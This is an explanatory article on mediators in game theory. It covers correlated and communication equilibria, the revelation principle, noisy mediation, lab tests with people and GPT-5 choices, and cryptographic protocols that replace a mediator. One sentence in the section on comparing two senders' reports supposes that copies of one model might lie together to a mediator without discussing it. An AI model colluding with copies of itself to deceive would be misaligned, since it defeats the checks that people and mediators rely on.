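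Suppose a mediator sends one randomly chosen agent to the first server alone on one occasion in 20, and two randomly chosen agents on the other 19. An agent told to use the second server thinks there is a 2/21 chance that only one agent is on the first. Switching to the first server would give it an expected 10 × 2/21 ≈ 0.95, less than the 1 it gets by obeying. If the mediator sent an agent there alone much more often, switching would become worthwhile. An agent told to use the first server gets at least 10. Average welfare is 70, more than three times the best Nash total. If the first server yields 1,000,000 to one user and 100 each to two, and the mediator sends an agent there alone once in 200 occasions, welfare is almost 26 times the best Nash total.

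In many ordinary games, the gain is small or zero. Ashlagi and colleagues examine congestion games in which each agent picks one facility and its payoff depends on how many others pick the same one. If there are two agents and crowding never helps, recommendations don't raise welfare. In the earlier game with a fast and a slow service provider, for example, a coin toss makes the agents' expected payoffs equal but leaves the total at 10. With any number of agents and two facilities whose payoffs fall linearly with use, the gain is at most 62%, and the best example in the paper reaches 12.5%.

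The mediation value can understate a mediator's usefulness, because it is calculated as if agents reach the best Nash equilibrium by themselves. For example, the GPT agents jammed one of two identical roads, even though the even split was both the best possible outcome and a Nash equilibrium. The mediation value was therefore 1, but a mediator that told 25 drivers to take each road would have given each driver a reason to obey.

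The ratio also assumes a mediator that picks the best scheme. Real mediators may be inept or self-interested, so *The Price of Mediation* (Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues, 2014) compares the worst correlated equilibrium with the worst Nash equilibrium. With two agents and two actions each, a mediator can reduce welfare to as little as two thirds of the worst Nash level, and in larger games to almost nothing.

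Chicken has such a scheme too. The mediator tells only the first agent to press ahead with probability 2/5, only the second with probability 2/5, and both with probability 1/5. An agent told to press ahead thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will hold back, so it doesn't gain by disobeying. An agent told to hold back knows that the other will press ahead, so it does best to obey. The agents block each other one time in five. Welfare is 7.2, lower than in any Nash equilibrium, so the agents' obedience doesn't show that a mediator is doing a good job.

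### What a recommendation can't change

In the prisoner's dilemma, every bracketed term in the obedience inequality for "cooperate" is −1, because defecting always earns 1 point more. The sum is therefore negative unless every probability in it is zero, so the mediator can never recommend cooperation and expect obedience. The same argument applies to any strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some particular alternative whatever the other agents do.

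Randomising doesn't get around this. Aumann gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields 2 each, mutual defection yields 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while its victim gets 0. If a coin decided who exploits whom, each agent would average 3, which is more than mutual cooperation yields. But the agent chosen as the victim would get 1 by defecting and 0 by obeying.

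Ashlagi and colleagues use a second ratio, the enforcement value, to measure how much welfare is lost because the mediator can only recommend. It is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium. For the loading bay, it is 12 / 10.5, or about 1.14. For a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields 100 each and mutual defection yields 1 each, it is 100, and it grows without limit as the reward for cooperation increases. It is also unbounded among three-agent games without dominated actions, so recommendations can fall far short outside social dilemmas too. Agents can still escape the prisoner's dilemma by delegating their choices.

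### Computing the recommendations

Finding the best recommendations is a linear programming problem, a standard kind of optimisation that maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns here are the probabilities of the joint actions, which must be non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy the obedience inequalities. The mediator usually maximises welfare, but could instead maximise the payoff of the worst-off agent. Chicken has four unknowns and four obedience inequalities.

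The number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of agents, since n agents with m actions each have m^n joint actions. Fifty drivers choosing between two roads have about 1.1 quadrillion joint actions, but only 100 obedience inequalities. If the drivers are interchangeable, only the number on each road matters, so 51 unknowns are enough. This shortcut doesn't work when agents have different payoffs or options.

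Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), in *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, ran into this problem in a simulated airport. Every four minutes, airlines decide which of their waiting aircraft should leave the gate, and a coordinator recommends choices that would reduce total delay. The full calculation took longer than four minutes once nine aircraft were waiting. Nine aircraft give only 512 joint actions, which is small for a linear program, so the solver may be partly responsible for the low limit.

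Their faster method first finds the joint actions that are Nash equilibria without randomising, then chooses the best mixture of them. It stayed within the time limit with 14 aircraft, the largest number tested. But the simulation found the equilibria by checking every joint action, so the running time of this step still grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. The method also loses the main advantage of private recommendations. In chicken, it could mix only the two outcomes in which one agent goes first, so welfare could never exceed 9. At the airport, it led to modestly more delay than the full calculation.

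*Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) compared recommendations with the current first-come-first-served practice in a related simulation of one hour of departures. Recommendations reduced the accumulated cost of delay by about 6% to 9%, depending on the method and on how well the coordinator knew the airlines' costs.

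The mediator's knowledge of the payoffs matters because an obedience inequality that holds for estimated payoffs may fail for the real ones. One remedy is to add a safety margin to every inequality, large enough that each holds with a chosen probability. In chicken, suppose the mediator's estimate of what an agent gains by obeying has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Under the best scheme, there is then a 50% chance that an agent told to hold back would gain by disobeying. For 90% confidence, the mediator needs a margin of about 0.38. It can then tell both agents to hold back in only 37% of games, and welfare falls to 10.1 if they obey. For 99% confidence, the figures are 28% and 9.8.

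In *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested such margins in a simulation of three queues of aircraft competing for two landing sites. Moderate confidence levels reduced the realised cost by 30% to 35% compared with recommendations that ignored the uncertainty. At very high levels the cost rose again, because the margins ruled out too many good schemes.

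The paper also shows that learning a payoff more precisely helps most when the uncertainty about it is large, the mediator makes the recommendation often, and the inequality in question limits the result. The simulated agents in these studies disobey only when they would gain by it, and the results depend on that assumption.

### Reaching a correlated equilibrium by learning

Agents can also arrive at a correlated equilibrium without a mediator or talk. Aumann proved that their joint behaviour forms one whenever they have the same prior beliefs and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff. Any private information that happens to be correlated can serve as the signals.

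The assumption of shared beliefs is essential, because almost any behaviour is possible without it. Aumann gives a zero-sum game in which two agents with different beliefs both expect to win 3. A mediator therefore needs agents to believe the probabilities it announces.

The theorem doesn't show how agents reach a correlated equilibrium. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes a rule for agents that play the same game many times. After playing an action a, an agent works out, for each alternative b, how much more it would have earned on average if it had played b every time it played a. This is its regret for b. In the next round, it switches to each alternative that has positive regret with a probability proportional to that regret, and repeats a with the remaining probability.

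If every agent follows this rule, all positive regrets shrink towards zero. This leads to correlated equilibrium if we treat the share of past rounds in which each joint action occurred as the probability that a mediator recommends it. The average regret for not playing b in place of a is then the obedience sum with its sign reversed. Once no positive regrets remain, the record of play satisfies every obedience inequality, and the agents have coordinated through their shared history instead of a mediator's signals.

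Many learning algorithms guarantee only that an agent has no regret, which is a weaker condition. Under the usual definition, which *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from, this means the agent does as well on average as it would have done with the best single action in every round. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that such learning leads to coarse correlated equilibria, although people often credit it with reaching correlated ones. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent must prefer following the recommendations to ignoring them all, but it might still want to disobey a particular one.

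With two actions per agent there is no difference, but with three there can be. Suppose two agents get 1 each whenever they go to the same one of two meeting places, and one of them can also take a slow route to the first place, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. If they alternate daily between the places together and this agent always takes the slow route to the first, it averages 0.95. Always taking the fast route to the first place would average only 0.5, so the agent has no regret in the usual sense. Yet the slow route is strictly dominated by the fast one, so no correlated equilibrium includes it. Hart and Mas-Colell's rule would detect the mistake because it compares the two routes on only the days when the agent took the slow one.

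Even the stronger kind of learning needn't lead to a good outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, it leads to defection. In chicken, the theorem allows any of the outcomes in the table above, including the one with welfare 7.2. Garrido-Merchán also notes that noisy independent learning tends to select the safer equilibrium over the one with higher payoffs. In Aumann's stag hunt, the safer equilibrium is catching rabbits, since hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner joins with probability above 7/8.

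Zhang and colleagues study a more powerful outsider, which watches the agents play, sends them signals and pays them for particular actions. It doesn't know their payoffs at first, so it learns them by repeatedly looking for the payments that leave an agent with as little as possible. These payments eventually cancel the differences in payoff between the agent's actions, which reveals those differences. The outsider can then steer any no-regret learners towards an equilibrium of its choice. The number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially with the number of joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Payments change the game, so this result doesn't carry over to a mediator that only recommends.

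### Do people and language models obey?

The obedience condition assumes that each agent expects the others to obey. In the best scheme for chicken, an agent told to press ahead should do so only if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to hold back. A less confident agent does better to hold back, even if it understands the scheme perfectly.

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found that such doubts matter. They had people play a version of the game of chicken and privately recommended actions from a correlated equilibrium with higher payoffs than the Nash equilibria allow. People were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations, but did follow them when playing against robots that always obeyed, even when another person received the robot's earnings. This last detail suggests that people had disobeyed because they didn't trust others to obey,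 rather than out of envy or a sense of fairness.

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, varied the quality of the recommendations given to people playing the game of chicken. Without recommendations, people played much as the randomised Nash equilibrium predicts. They followed recommendations only when these came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria. They didn't follow recommendations that offered high payoffs but gave them a reason to disobey.

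They also declined to follow a scheme that, like the one with a welfare of 7.2, satisfied the obedience condition but gave lower payoffs than any Nash equilibrium. So the condition is necessary but not sufficient for recommendations to be followed, at least by people. This reluctance gives people some protection against a bad mediator, which software agents that only check the inequalities would lack. In a later experiment by Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), unequal payoffs made recommendations less effective.

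Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 one-shot choices from six versions of GPT-5 in twelve games with two players and two actions each. These data do not directly test obedience. Their model of behaviour lets each obedience inequality fail by a limited amount, called slack, and predicts the most random distribution that this permits. They compared it with a standard model in which players choose independently and are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff.

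The researchers scored both models by how far the predicted frequencies of joint actions were from the observed ones, with zero as a perfect score. For pairs of language models, the new model scored 0.235 and the standard one 0.243, a difference of 3%. For pairs of people, the new model scored 0.004 and the standard one 0.009. When the researchers combined the separate choices of people and language models into artificial pairs, the standard model did better.

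The small advantage for pairs of language models is weak evidence that they behave as if they followed correlated recommendations. The new model has four adjustable slack values in these games, while the standard one has a single parameter, and the researchers tested both on the same data used to fit them. Because the choices were one-shot, the two language models also had no shared history that could correlate their actions. Some pairs were very predictable in larger games. In one with three actions per player, three of the pairings among GPT-5 models chose the only non-random Nash equilibrium 98% to 99% of the time.

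## Mediators that also collect private information: communication equilibrium

A mediator that only recommends actions has to know the agents' payoffs in advance. If the payoffs depend on the agents' types, meaning their private information, it has to ask, and the agents may lie. Roger Myerson in 1982 and Françoise Forges in 1986 worked out what a mediator can still achieve. Their scheme has four steps:

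1. Each agent privately reports its type to the mediator.
2. The mediator applies a rule that it published beforehand. For every possible set of reports, the rule gives a probability distribution over joint actions, and the mediator draws one joint action from it.
3. The mediator privately tells each agent its own part of that joint action.
4. Each agent then does whatever it likes.

Such a scheme is a communication equilibrium if every agent does best by reporting honestly and obeying the mediator. When each agent has only one possible type, there is nothing to report, and the definition reduces to correlated equilibrium.

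### Lying and disobeying together

Consider one agent with true type t, while the others have types s. Let μ(a, c | t, s) be the probability that the rule recommends action a to this agent and actions c to the others. Let q(s | t) be the probability the agent gives to the others' types, and u its payoff. The scheme is a communication equilibrium if, for every agent and every t,

Σ q(s | t) μ(a, c | t, s) u(a, c, t, s) ≥ Σ q(s | t) μ(a, c | r, s) u(δ(a), c, t, s)

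for every report r the agent could make and every plan δ it could follow afterwards. A plan says which action to take after each possible recommendation. Both sums run over all s, a and c. The left side is the agent's expected payoff from honesty and obedience, and the right side is its payoff from reporting r and then following δ, with the other agents honest and obedient in both cases.

The inequality covers disobedience alone when r is the true type, and lying alone when δ means "do as recommended". It must also hold when the agent both lies and disobeys, which economists call a double deviation. A scheme can satisfy the inequality in the first two cases and still violate it in the third.

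Suppose a driver is either a courier, who wants the quieter of two roads, or a street vendor, who wants the busier one. Either road is equally likely to be the quiet one, and the mediator knows which it is from a resident with no stake in the matter. The driver gets 10 on the road it wants, 0 on the other one, and 6 for staying at home. Residents dislike vendors, so the mediator sends couriers to the quiet road and tells vendors to stay at home. A vendor has these options:

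| Report | Action | Vendor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | Stays at home | 6 |
| **Honest** | Picks a road blindly | 5 |
| **Claims to be a courier** | Takes the recommended road | 0 |
| **Claims to be a courier** | Takes the other road | 10 |

Lying alone costs the vendor 6 and disobeying alone costs it 1, but doing both gains it 4.

An agent that lies to the mediator about its type usually has a reason to disobey the recommendation, because the mediator fits the recommendation to the reported type. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* studies firms that know their own demand and compete on price. In that model, a firm that understates its demand by one unit gets a recommended price one unit below its best price, so it charges one unit more than recommended.

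### The revelation principle

The revelation principle shows that a mediator cannot achieve more than the scheme above by holding several rounds of questions, passing on hints, or letting agents speak in code. For any equilibrium of such a procedure, the mediator could instead ask each agent for its type once, work out privately what every agent would have said and done in the original procedure, and recommend the resulting actions. Lying to this mediator has the same effect as imitating another type throughout the original procedure, and disobeying it has the same effect as choosing a different action at the end. Agents could not gain from either deviation in the original equilibrium, so they cannot gain from lying or disobeying here.

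This simplifies the search for a good scheme, since only those in which agents report honestly and obey the mediator need checking. The inequalities are linear in the probabilities μ, so in a small game a linear program can find the best rule, as it can for correlated equilibrium.

The principle also covers direct talk. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* explains that a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium that agents could reach by talking among themselves, however long they talk, so the best mediated outcome is never worse than the best outcome of talk.

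The argument depends on the mediator being bound by its rule. If the mediator could reconsider after reading the reports, agents might have good reason to withhold information, and a scheme with dishonest reports might do better than any honest one. The argument also depends on every type being able to send every report, so it doesn't cover agents that can prove some of what they know. Agents must also be able to report their types in practice, and an AI agent's type might include a long list of instructions and documents. The principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium under the rule, and there may be others in which agents lie.

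### How noise makes honesty cheaper

Economists have calculated exactly how much a mediator adds in a model that covers the job applicant who wanted a firm to think her slightly better than she was. A sender knows a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action y and loses (y − θ)². The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so its preferred action is always b higher than the receiver's. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, found the best mediator for every value of the bias b.

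When b = 0.2, a receiver with no message chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average. In one round of talk, the sender can say whether θ is below or above 0.1, and the receiver responds with 0.05 or 0.55. A sender at 0.1 wants 0.3, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to lie. The receiver's expected loss falls to 0.061. However, the sender says "low" only one time in ten, so the receiver usually learns little.

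A cutoff at 0.2 would be more informative, but one round of talk can't sustain it. The receiver would respond with 0.1 or 0.6, and a sender at 0.2 would exaggerate to get 0.6 because 0.6 is closer to the 0.4 it wants.

The best mediator makes this cutoff work. If the sender reports a number below 0.2, the mediator recommends 0.2. If the sender reports a higher number, the mediator recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16. Because a recommendation of 0.2 sometimes comes from a high θ, the average θ behind it is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the receiver does best to obey. A sender with θ = 0.2 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.2 and 0.6, so it no longer gains by exaggerating.

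The noise reduces what the sender loses by being honest, because the receiver reacts less strongly to a low report. It also destroys some information. If the sender were honest without the noise, a cutoff at 0.2 would give the receiver an expected loss of 0.043. The noise adds 0.010, for a total of 0.053, which is still less than the 0.061 from one round of talk. The sender gains as much as the receiver, because under talk or mediation its expected loss is always the receiver's plus b².

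The sender can't add this noise itself. At θ = 0.8 it wants an action of 1.0, so it would never choose a message that leads to 0.2. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a faulty channel, which sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one, would work as well as a mediator.

Their formula for the receiver's loss under the best mediator is b(1 − b)/3. The table compares this loss with the losses under the alternatives. In the last column, the receiver must carry out the third party's decision, and the best rule gives the sender the action it wants up to a cap of 1 − b.

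| Bias b | No message | One round of talk | Best mediator | Binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| **0.2** | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| **0.3** | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| **0.4** | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| **0.5** | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The mediator improves most on one round of talk at b = 0.25, where talk first becomes useless but the mediator still cuts the loss by a quarter. Making the decision binding often helps more than adding the mediator.

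Longer talk narrows the gap. Goltsman and colleagues prove that two rounds match the best mediator when b is at most 1/8, and that no finite number of rounds does when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. To match the mediator at b = 0.2, talk would have to give a sender at θ = 0 its ideal action, 0.2, for certain. They show that in direct talk, every sender with θ up to 0.4, and no other, must then get 0.2 too. But a sender just below 0.4 wants almost 0.6. It could get an action between 0.4 and 0.7 by pretending to have a higher θ, and it would prefer any of these to 0.2. Under the mediator, most senders just below 0.4 get 0.6 without pretending.

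### When a mediator adds nothing to talk

In that model, the receiver can choose any number. But *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* proves that a mediator between one informed sender and a receiver with only two actions can't improve on direct talk for either of them.

To see why, suppose the receiver either buys or doesn't. A sender that wants a sale will make whichever report gives the best chance of one, so an honest scheme has to give every such sender the same chance. The same goes for senders that don't want a sale, so the mediator has only two probabilities to choose, one for each group. If the receiver would want to follow the sender's preference after learning it, the best scheme for both is to follow it every time, and the sender can achieve that by stating its preference directly. If not, even a mediator can't convey anything useful.

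A mediator might still benefit an outsider in such a game. In one of the paper's examples, a quarter of the time the mediator gets the receiver to take an action that benefits the outsider but leaves both sides with nothing. Direct talk never leads to that outcome.

With three actions, a mediator can help both sides. The paper describes a game with three equally likely states. In each state, the sender and the receiver prefer different actions. The mediator asks the sender for the state, then tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two preferred actions to recommend. The receiver can't tell which side prefers the recommended action and has no better guess, so it follows the recommendation. Each side gets its preferred action half the time, and the paper proves that direct talk always gives both a lower payoff.

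*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) gives a general condition for senders that care only about what the receiver does, as most sellers do. In its main example, a platform passes on a seller's claims about a product. Suppose a program suits either general users or specialists. The potential buyers are two general users and one specialist, and they all think there is a 20% chance that it suits specialists. The program costs 1/3 and is worth 1 to anyone it suits and nothing to anyone else, so each person buys if they think there is at least a 1/3 chance that it suits them.

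If the seller talks to buyers directly, it sells two copies on average. Every message it uses must lead to the same number of sales, since otherwise it would always send the better one. The best platform does the following with the seller's report:

| Seller reports | Platform announces | Probability | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | "General" | 2/3 | 2 |
| **General** | "Could be either" | 1/3 | 3 |
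| **Specialist** | "Could be either" | 2/3 | 3 |
| **Specialist** | "Specialist" | 1/3 | 1 |

After the platform announces "could be either", the chance that the program suits specialists is exactly 1/3, so all three people are willing to buy. Both reports lead to 2.33 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. The platform needs the announcement "specialist", even though it hurts the seller.

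A platform that could check the product itself would label every specialist program and half of the general ones "could be either", and sales would average 2.6. This fails if the platform relies on unchecked reports, because every seller would claim to have a specialist program and sell three copies. Corrao and Dai prove that, for such senders, whenever checking the facts would beat direct talk, a mediator that relies on reports does worse than one that checks.

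Their condition for a mediator to beat talk is roughly that a small shift in the receiver's belief helps the sender while a larger shift in the same direction hurts it. The mediator can use the larger shift to keep the smaller one credible. In the example, sales rise from two to three and then fall to one as buyers become more confident that the program is for specialists. The mediator adds nothing if stronger belief always helps the seller, as when the seller just wants buyers to think a product is good.

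Competing agents also choose their own actions. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, each firm reports to a mediator and then sets its own price, and it benefits when its rivals charge more. If the private information concerns production costs, no mediator can get useful information from the firms. A firm with high costs charges more, and rivals who learned of its costs would charge more too. But a firm with low costs gains more from high rival prices, because it earns more on each extra sale, so it would claim to have high costs.

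If the private information concerns demand, a mediator can sometimes succeed, provided that demand varies enough. Suppose two firms have no production costs and competition is moderate, meaning that a firm's demand falls by 1/2 for each unit it adds to its own price and rises by 1/4 for each unit its rival adds. If a firm's demand at a price of zero averages 10, communication is possible only if the lowest possible value of that demand is below 2.

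The mediator asks each firm whether its demand is high or low. If all say "low", it sometimes sends a message reserved for that case. A firm that reports low demand gives up the higher prices its rivals would charge if it claimed high demand, but it sometimes learns that their demand is low too and can adjust its own price. With public talk, a firm hears the same things from its rivals whatever it says itself, so it lacks this reason to report low demand, and in this model all firms would claim high demand.

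Whenever this kind of mediation works, it can make every firm better off, whatever its demand. Sharing all the information would raise joint profits further, but no mediator could then get honest reports, because each firm would receive the same information whatever it reported. These comparisons leave out the effects on buyers. One of the cases that motivated the paper is RealPage, whose software recommended apartment rents using nonpublic data from competing landlords.

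### Comparing two reports

In all these examples, at most one agent knows each fact. If two agents know the same fact, the mediator can compare their reports. In *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)*, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2022) study two senders that both know the state and a receiver with two actions, A and B.

Senders who want the same thing will report honestly under a suitable rule if the probability of A in every state where they want A is at least as high as in any state where they want B. A single sender would require the same probability of A in all the states where it wants A. With two senders, the probability can vary across those states because the mediator can deter lying by how it responds to mismatched reports. If the reports name different states and the senders want A in both, the mediator recommends B. If they want A in one and B in the other, it uses the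 average of the two states' probabilities, so a sender who lies alone doesn't gain.

The paper gives an algorithm for finding the best rule for the senders, and illustrates it with an example that has six equally likely states. The senders get 1 when the receiver takes the action they want. The last column shows how much the receiver gains when it gets what it wants at the senders' expense.

| State | Senders want | Receiver wants | Receiver's gain |
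|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | B | B | – |
| **2** | A | A | – |
| **3** | A | B | 1.9 |
| **4** | A | B | 2.1 |
| **5** | B | A | 1 |
| **6** | B | A | 2 |

The algorithm starts with a rule that gives the senders everything they want. Here the receiver would average 0.5 under that rule, but it could get 1 by ignoring the mediator and always choosing B, so the rule has to give it more. The algorithm ranks the states in which the two sides disagree by how much the receiver gains per unit the senders lose. It then fixes a threshold and works down the list, moving the probability of A towards the threshold in each state until the receiver is just willing to obey. The threshold ensures that the honesty condition holds. The algorithm needs to try only about one threshold per state, so sorting the list takes most of the steps. With n states, the number of steps grows in proportion to n log n.

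In the example, the best threshold is zero. State 4 switches entirely to B. State 6 comes next but can't change, because this threshold doesn't allow the receiver to choose A where the senders want B. State 3 then switches to B with probability 9/19, which brings the receiver to its average of 1. The senders average 0.754, compared with 0.750 and 0.667 at thresholds of one half and one.

A single sender talking directly to the receiver would get 0.5, and a single sender whose claims the mediator could verify would get 0.758. A second report therefore helps almost as much as verification in this example. But the scheme assumes that the senders don't lie together. In state 4, both would gain if they both reported state 2. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so they might do this without discussing it.

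If the senders have opposing interests, the rule must treat alike all states in which they disagree in the same way. With three or more fully informed senders, the mediator can follow the majority, so no single sender can change the result.

### Tests with people

All these results assume that agents find and follow the honest equilibrium. Blume, Lai and Lim tested this in 2019 with a sender and a receiver. Their mediator garbled messages so that honesty was an equilibrium, while in theory direct talk could convey nothing. According to *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), mediation made senders more truthful and raised payoffs moderately, but not by the full amount possible, because people did not always follow the equilibrium.

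Casella and colleagues ran a harder test, based on the model of conflict in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2011), in which both sides have private information. In that model, a mediator reduces the risk of conflict when the potential conflict is intense or when the two sides know little about each other. The mediator does this by not telling either side exactly what the other has reported.

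In the experiment, two people divided 100 points. Each was privately either strong or weak. If they failed to agree, 30 points disappeared. Two people of the same type then got 35 each, while a strong person facing a weak one took all 70. In one condition, each person sent a message directly to the other and then made a demand. In another, they reported to a computer, which followed a rule that everyone could see. When strong and weak were equally likely, the rule was:

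| Reports | Computer's proposal |
|---|---|
| **Both weak** | 50–50 |
| **One strong, one weak** | 70–30 in favour of the strong with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| **Both strong** | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise no proposal |

If the computer made no proposal, or if either person rejected it, conflict followed. If both people reported honestly and accepted every proposal, there would be peace 87.5% of the time, which is more than direct talk can achieve in theory.

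The computer's refusals are meant to discourage weak people from claiming to be strong. A weak person expects 43.75 points from reporting honestly and the same from claiming to be strong, since a refusal would then leave them with nothing against a strong opponent. The 50–50 proposals hide the opponent's report. A strong person who gets one thinks there is a 3/7 chance that the opponent is weak, and expects 50 points whether they accept or fight.

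A strong person can also deviate twice, by claiming to be weak and then rejecting every proposal. This brings an expected 52.5 points, the same as honesty and obedience, while claiming to be weak and accepting the proposals brings only 43.75. The rule therefore gives people no reason to prefer honesty and obedience at any of these decisions.

The 144 participants played 20 rounds under each of the two arrangements. Half of them played a version in which one person in three was strong and the computer followed a different rule.

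| | Honest weak players, direct talk | Honest weak players, mediator | Peace, direct talk | Peace, mediator | Peace in theory, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half strong** | 31% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **One third strong** | 30% | 64% | 49% | 46% | 77.8% |

The mediator made weak people much more honest, but the differences in peace between the two arrangements were not statistically significant.

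In the version with equal numbers, honest strong people rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals. Lying by weak people gave them a reason to. If all strong people are honest but only 57% of weak ones are, a strong person who receives a 50–50 proposal faces a weak opponent slightly more often than the rule was designed to produce, and fighting brings 51.2 points on average instead of 50. Casella and colleagues prove that, with this kind of concealment, any amount of lying makes it best for an honest strong person to reject every 50–50 proposal. People were more peaceful than this, perhaps because they gave up so little by accepting. Software agents that calculate exactly would reject more of these proposals.

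When one person in three was strong, the rule didn't conceal anything, and a little lying wouldn't have made rejection worthwhile. Yet peace was still much less common than the theory predicted, again partly because weak people lied. Some strong people also made a double deviation, claiming to be weak and then rejecting the computer's proposals. They could expect the same number of points by being honest, but their deviation led to conflicts that honesty would have avoided.

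The researchers also let participants act as mediators, without a published rule. Peace was then less common than under either of the other arrangements, at 50% and 40%. The mediators earned the most points for a proposal that both sides accepted, fewer for refusing to mediate, and the fewest for a rejected proposal. In the version with equal numbers, they refused in only 36% of cases when both sides reported being strong, while the computer's rule was to refuse in half. A mediator that is reluctant to refuse gives weak participants less reason to report their strength honestly.

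A less ambitious rule might work better in practice. For the version with equal numbers, Casella and colleagues calculate that the best rule without concealment would bring peace 80% of the time if everyone were honest. That is 7.5 percentage points below the optimal rule's theoretical rate, but honest strong people would still want to accept 50–50 proposals if a few others lied. The experiment didn't test this rule, and the version with fewer strong people shows that removing concealment isn't enough. A mediator for real agents probably also has to make honesty and obedience better than the alternatives by a margin large enough for people or software to notice.

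## When direct talk can replace a mediator

Mediators that recommend actions or collect reports only calculate and pass on messages, so agents that can talk might do the same work themselves. Suppose that no agent gains by lying or disobeying under some mediated scheme. Theorists say that talk implements the mediator if the agents can talk among themselves and then act so that two conditions hold. Every joint action must be as likely as it was under the mediator, whatever the agents' types, and no agent can gain by cheating, either while talking or when acting. Mediators that act for agents are different, because talk can't bind anyone.

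The main difficulty is keeping the recommendations private, which the best scheme for the two agents at the loading bay requires. If either agent made the random draw, it would see both recommendations, and public talk would reveal them to everyone. But agents can also send private or encrypted messages.

### Four agents sharing the mediator's job

In *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, Bárány (1992) proved that four or more agents can always replace the mediator in games without private information. A method Françoise Forges published in 1990 extends this result to games with private information. Two of the four agents can be helpers who don't play the game. According to *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024), every message after the opening stage of Bárány's protocol comes from two different agents,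 so the recipient notices if one of them lies.

Cryptographers had already proved a stronger result in 1988. They were studying secure multiparty computation, in which a group calculates something from its members' private data and each member learns only its own output. Halpern says the two fields worked on the problem for over 20 years without contact.

The cryptographers' method relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. To share the number 5 among four agents, its holder picks a random multiplier, say 3, and gives agent x the remainder when 5 + 3x is divided by 11. The shares are 8, 0, 3 and 6. One share reveals nothing because every possible secret fits it with some multiplier. Two shares are enough to work out both the multiplier and the secret.

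If one of the four agents reports a false share, the other three shares still lie on a single line, and no other line passes through three of the four points. The agents can therefore recover the secret and identify the liar. With only three agents and one false share, every pair of points lies on some line, so nobody can tell which two shares are true.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) sets out a protocol of this kind. For two delivery agents and two helpers, it works like this:

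1. Each of the four picks a random number from 1 to 4 and shares it among all of them. In a game with private information, the agents share their types in the same way.
2. They calculate with the shares. Adding their shares of two secrets, for example, gives them shares of the sum. Other operations take extra messages. The total of the four random numbers, counted modulo 4, selects one of four equally likely pairs of recommendations, two of which are "both hold back".
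3. The agents never reconstruct this total. They calculate shares of each recommendation instead, and send them only to the delivery agent it is meant for.
4. Each delivery agent reconstructs its own recommendation from at least three matching shares, and follows it.

A single cheating agent can't bias the draw, because it has to share its number before it knows the others. It also can't block the result by going silent, because three shares are enough.

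Messages of finite length can produce only rational probabilities (exact fractions), so these results don't cover schemes that need irrational ones. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) proposes using encryption to overcome this limit.

### Two agents with encryption

Two agents have no third agent to share secrets with, but they can use encryption, which lets an agent hold a message without being able to read it. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) uses this to implement any correlated equilibrium between two agents whose computing power is too limited to break the encryption.

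At the loading bay, agents A and B start from a public list of four equally likely entries, each a pair. The first pair appears twice because it should come up half the time.

| Pair | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Hold back | Hold back |
| **2** | Hold back | Hold back |
| **3** | Press ahead | Hold back |
| **4** | Hold back | Press ahead |

The agents then go through four steps:

1. A shuffles the pairs, encrypts all eight entries separately so that only it can read them, and sends them to B. Suppose the new order is 3, 1, 4, 2.
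2. B picks a position at random, say the second. It re-encrypts A's entry there, which makes the entry look different without changing what it decrypts to, and sends it back.
3. A decrypts the entry and reads "hold back". Three positions contain that entry for A, and because of the re-encryption A can't tell which of them B picked.
4. A reveals B's entries in their shuffled order: hold back, hold back, press ahead, hold back. It also reveals the random numbers it used to encrypt them, so B can check them against the original message. B reads the second entry, "hold back".

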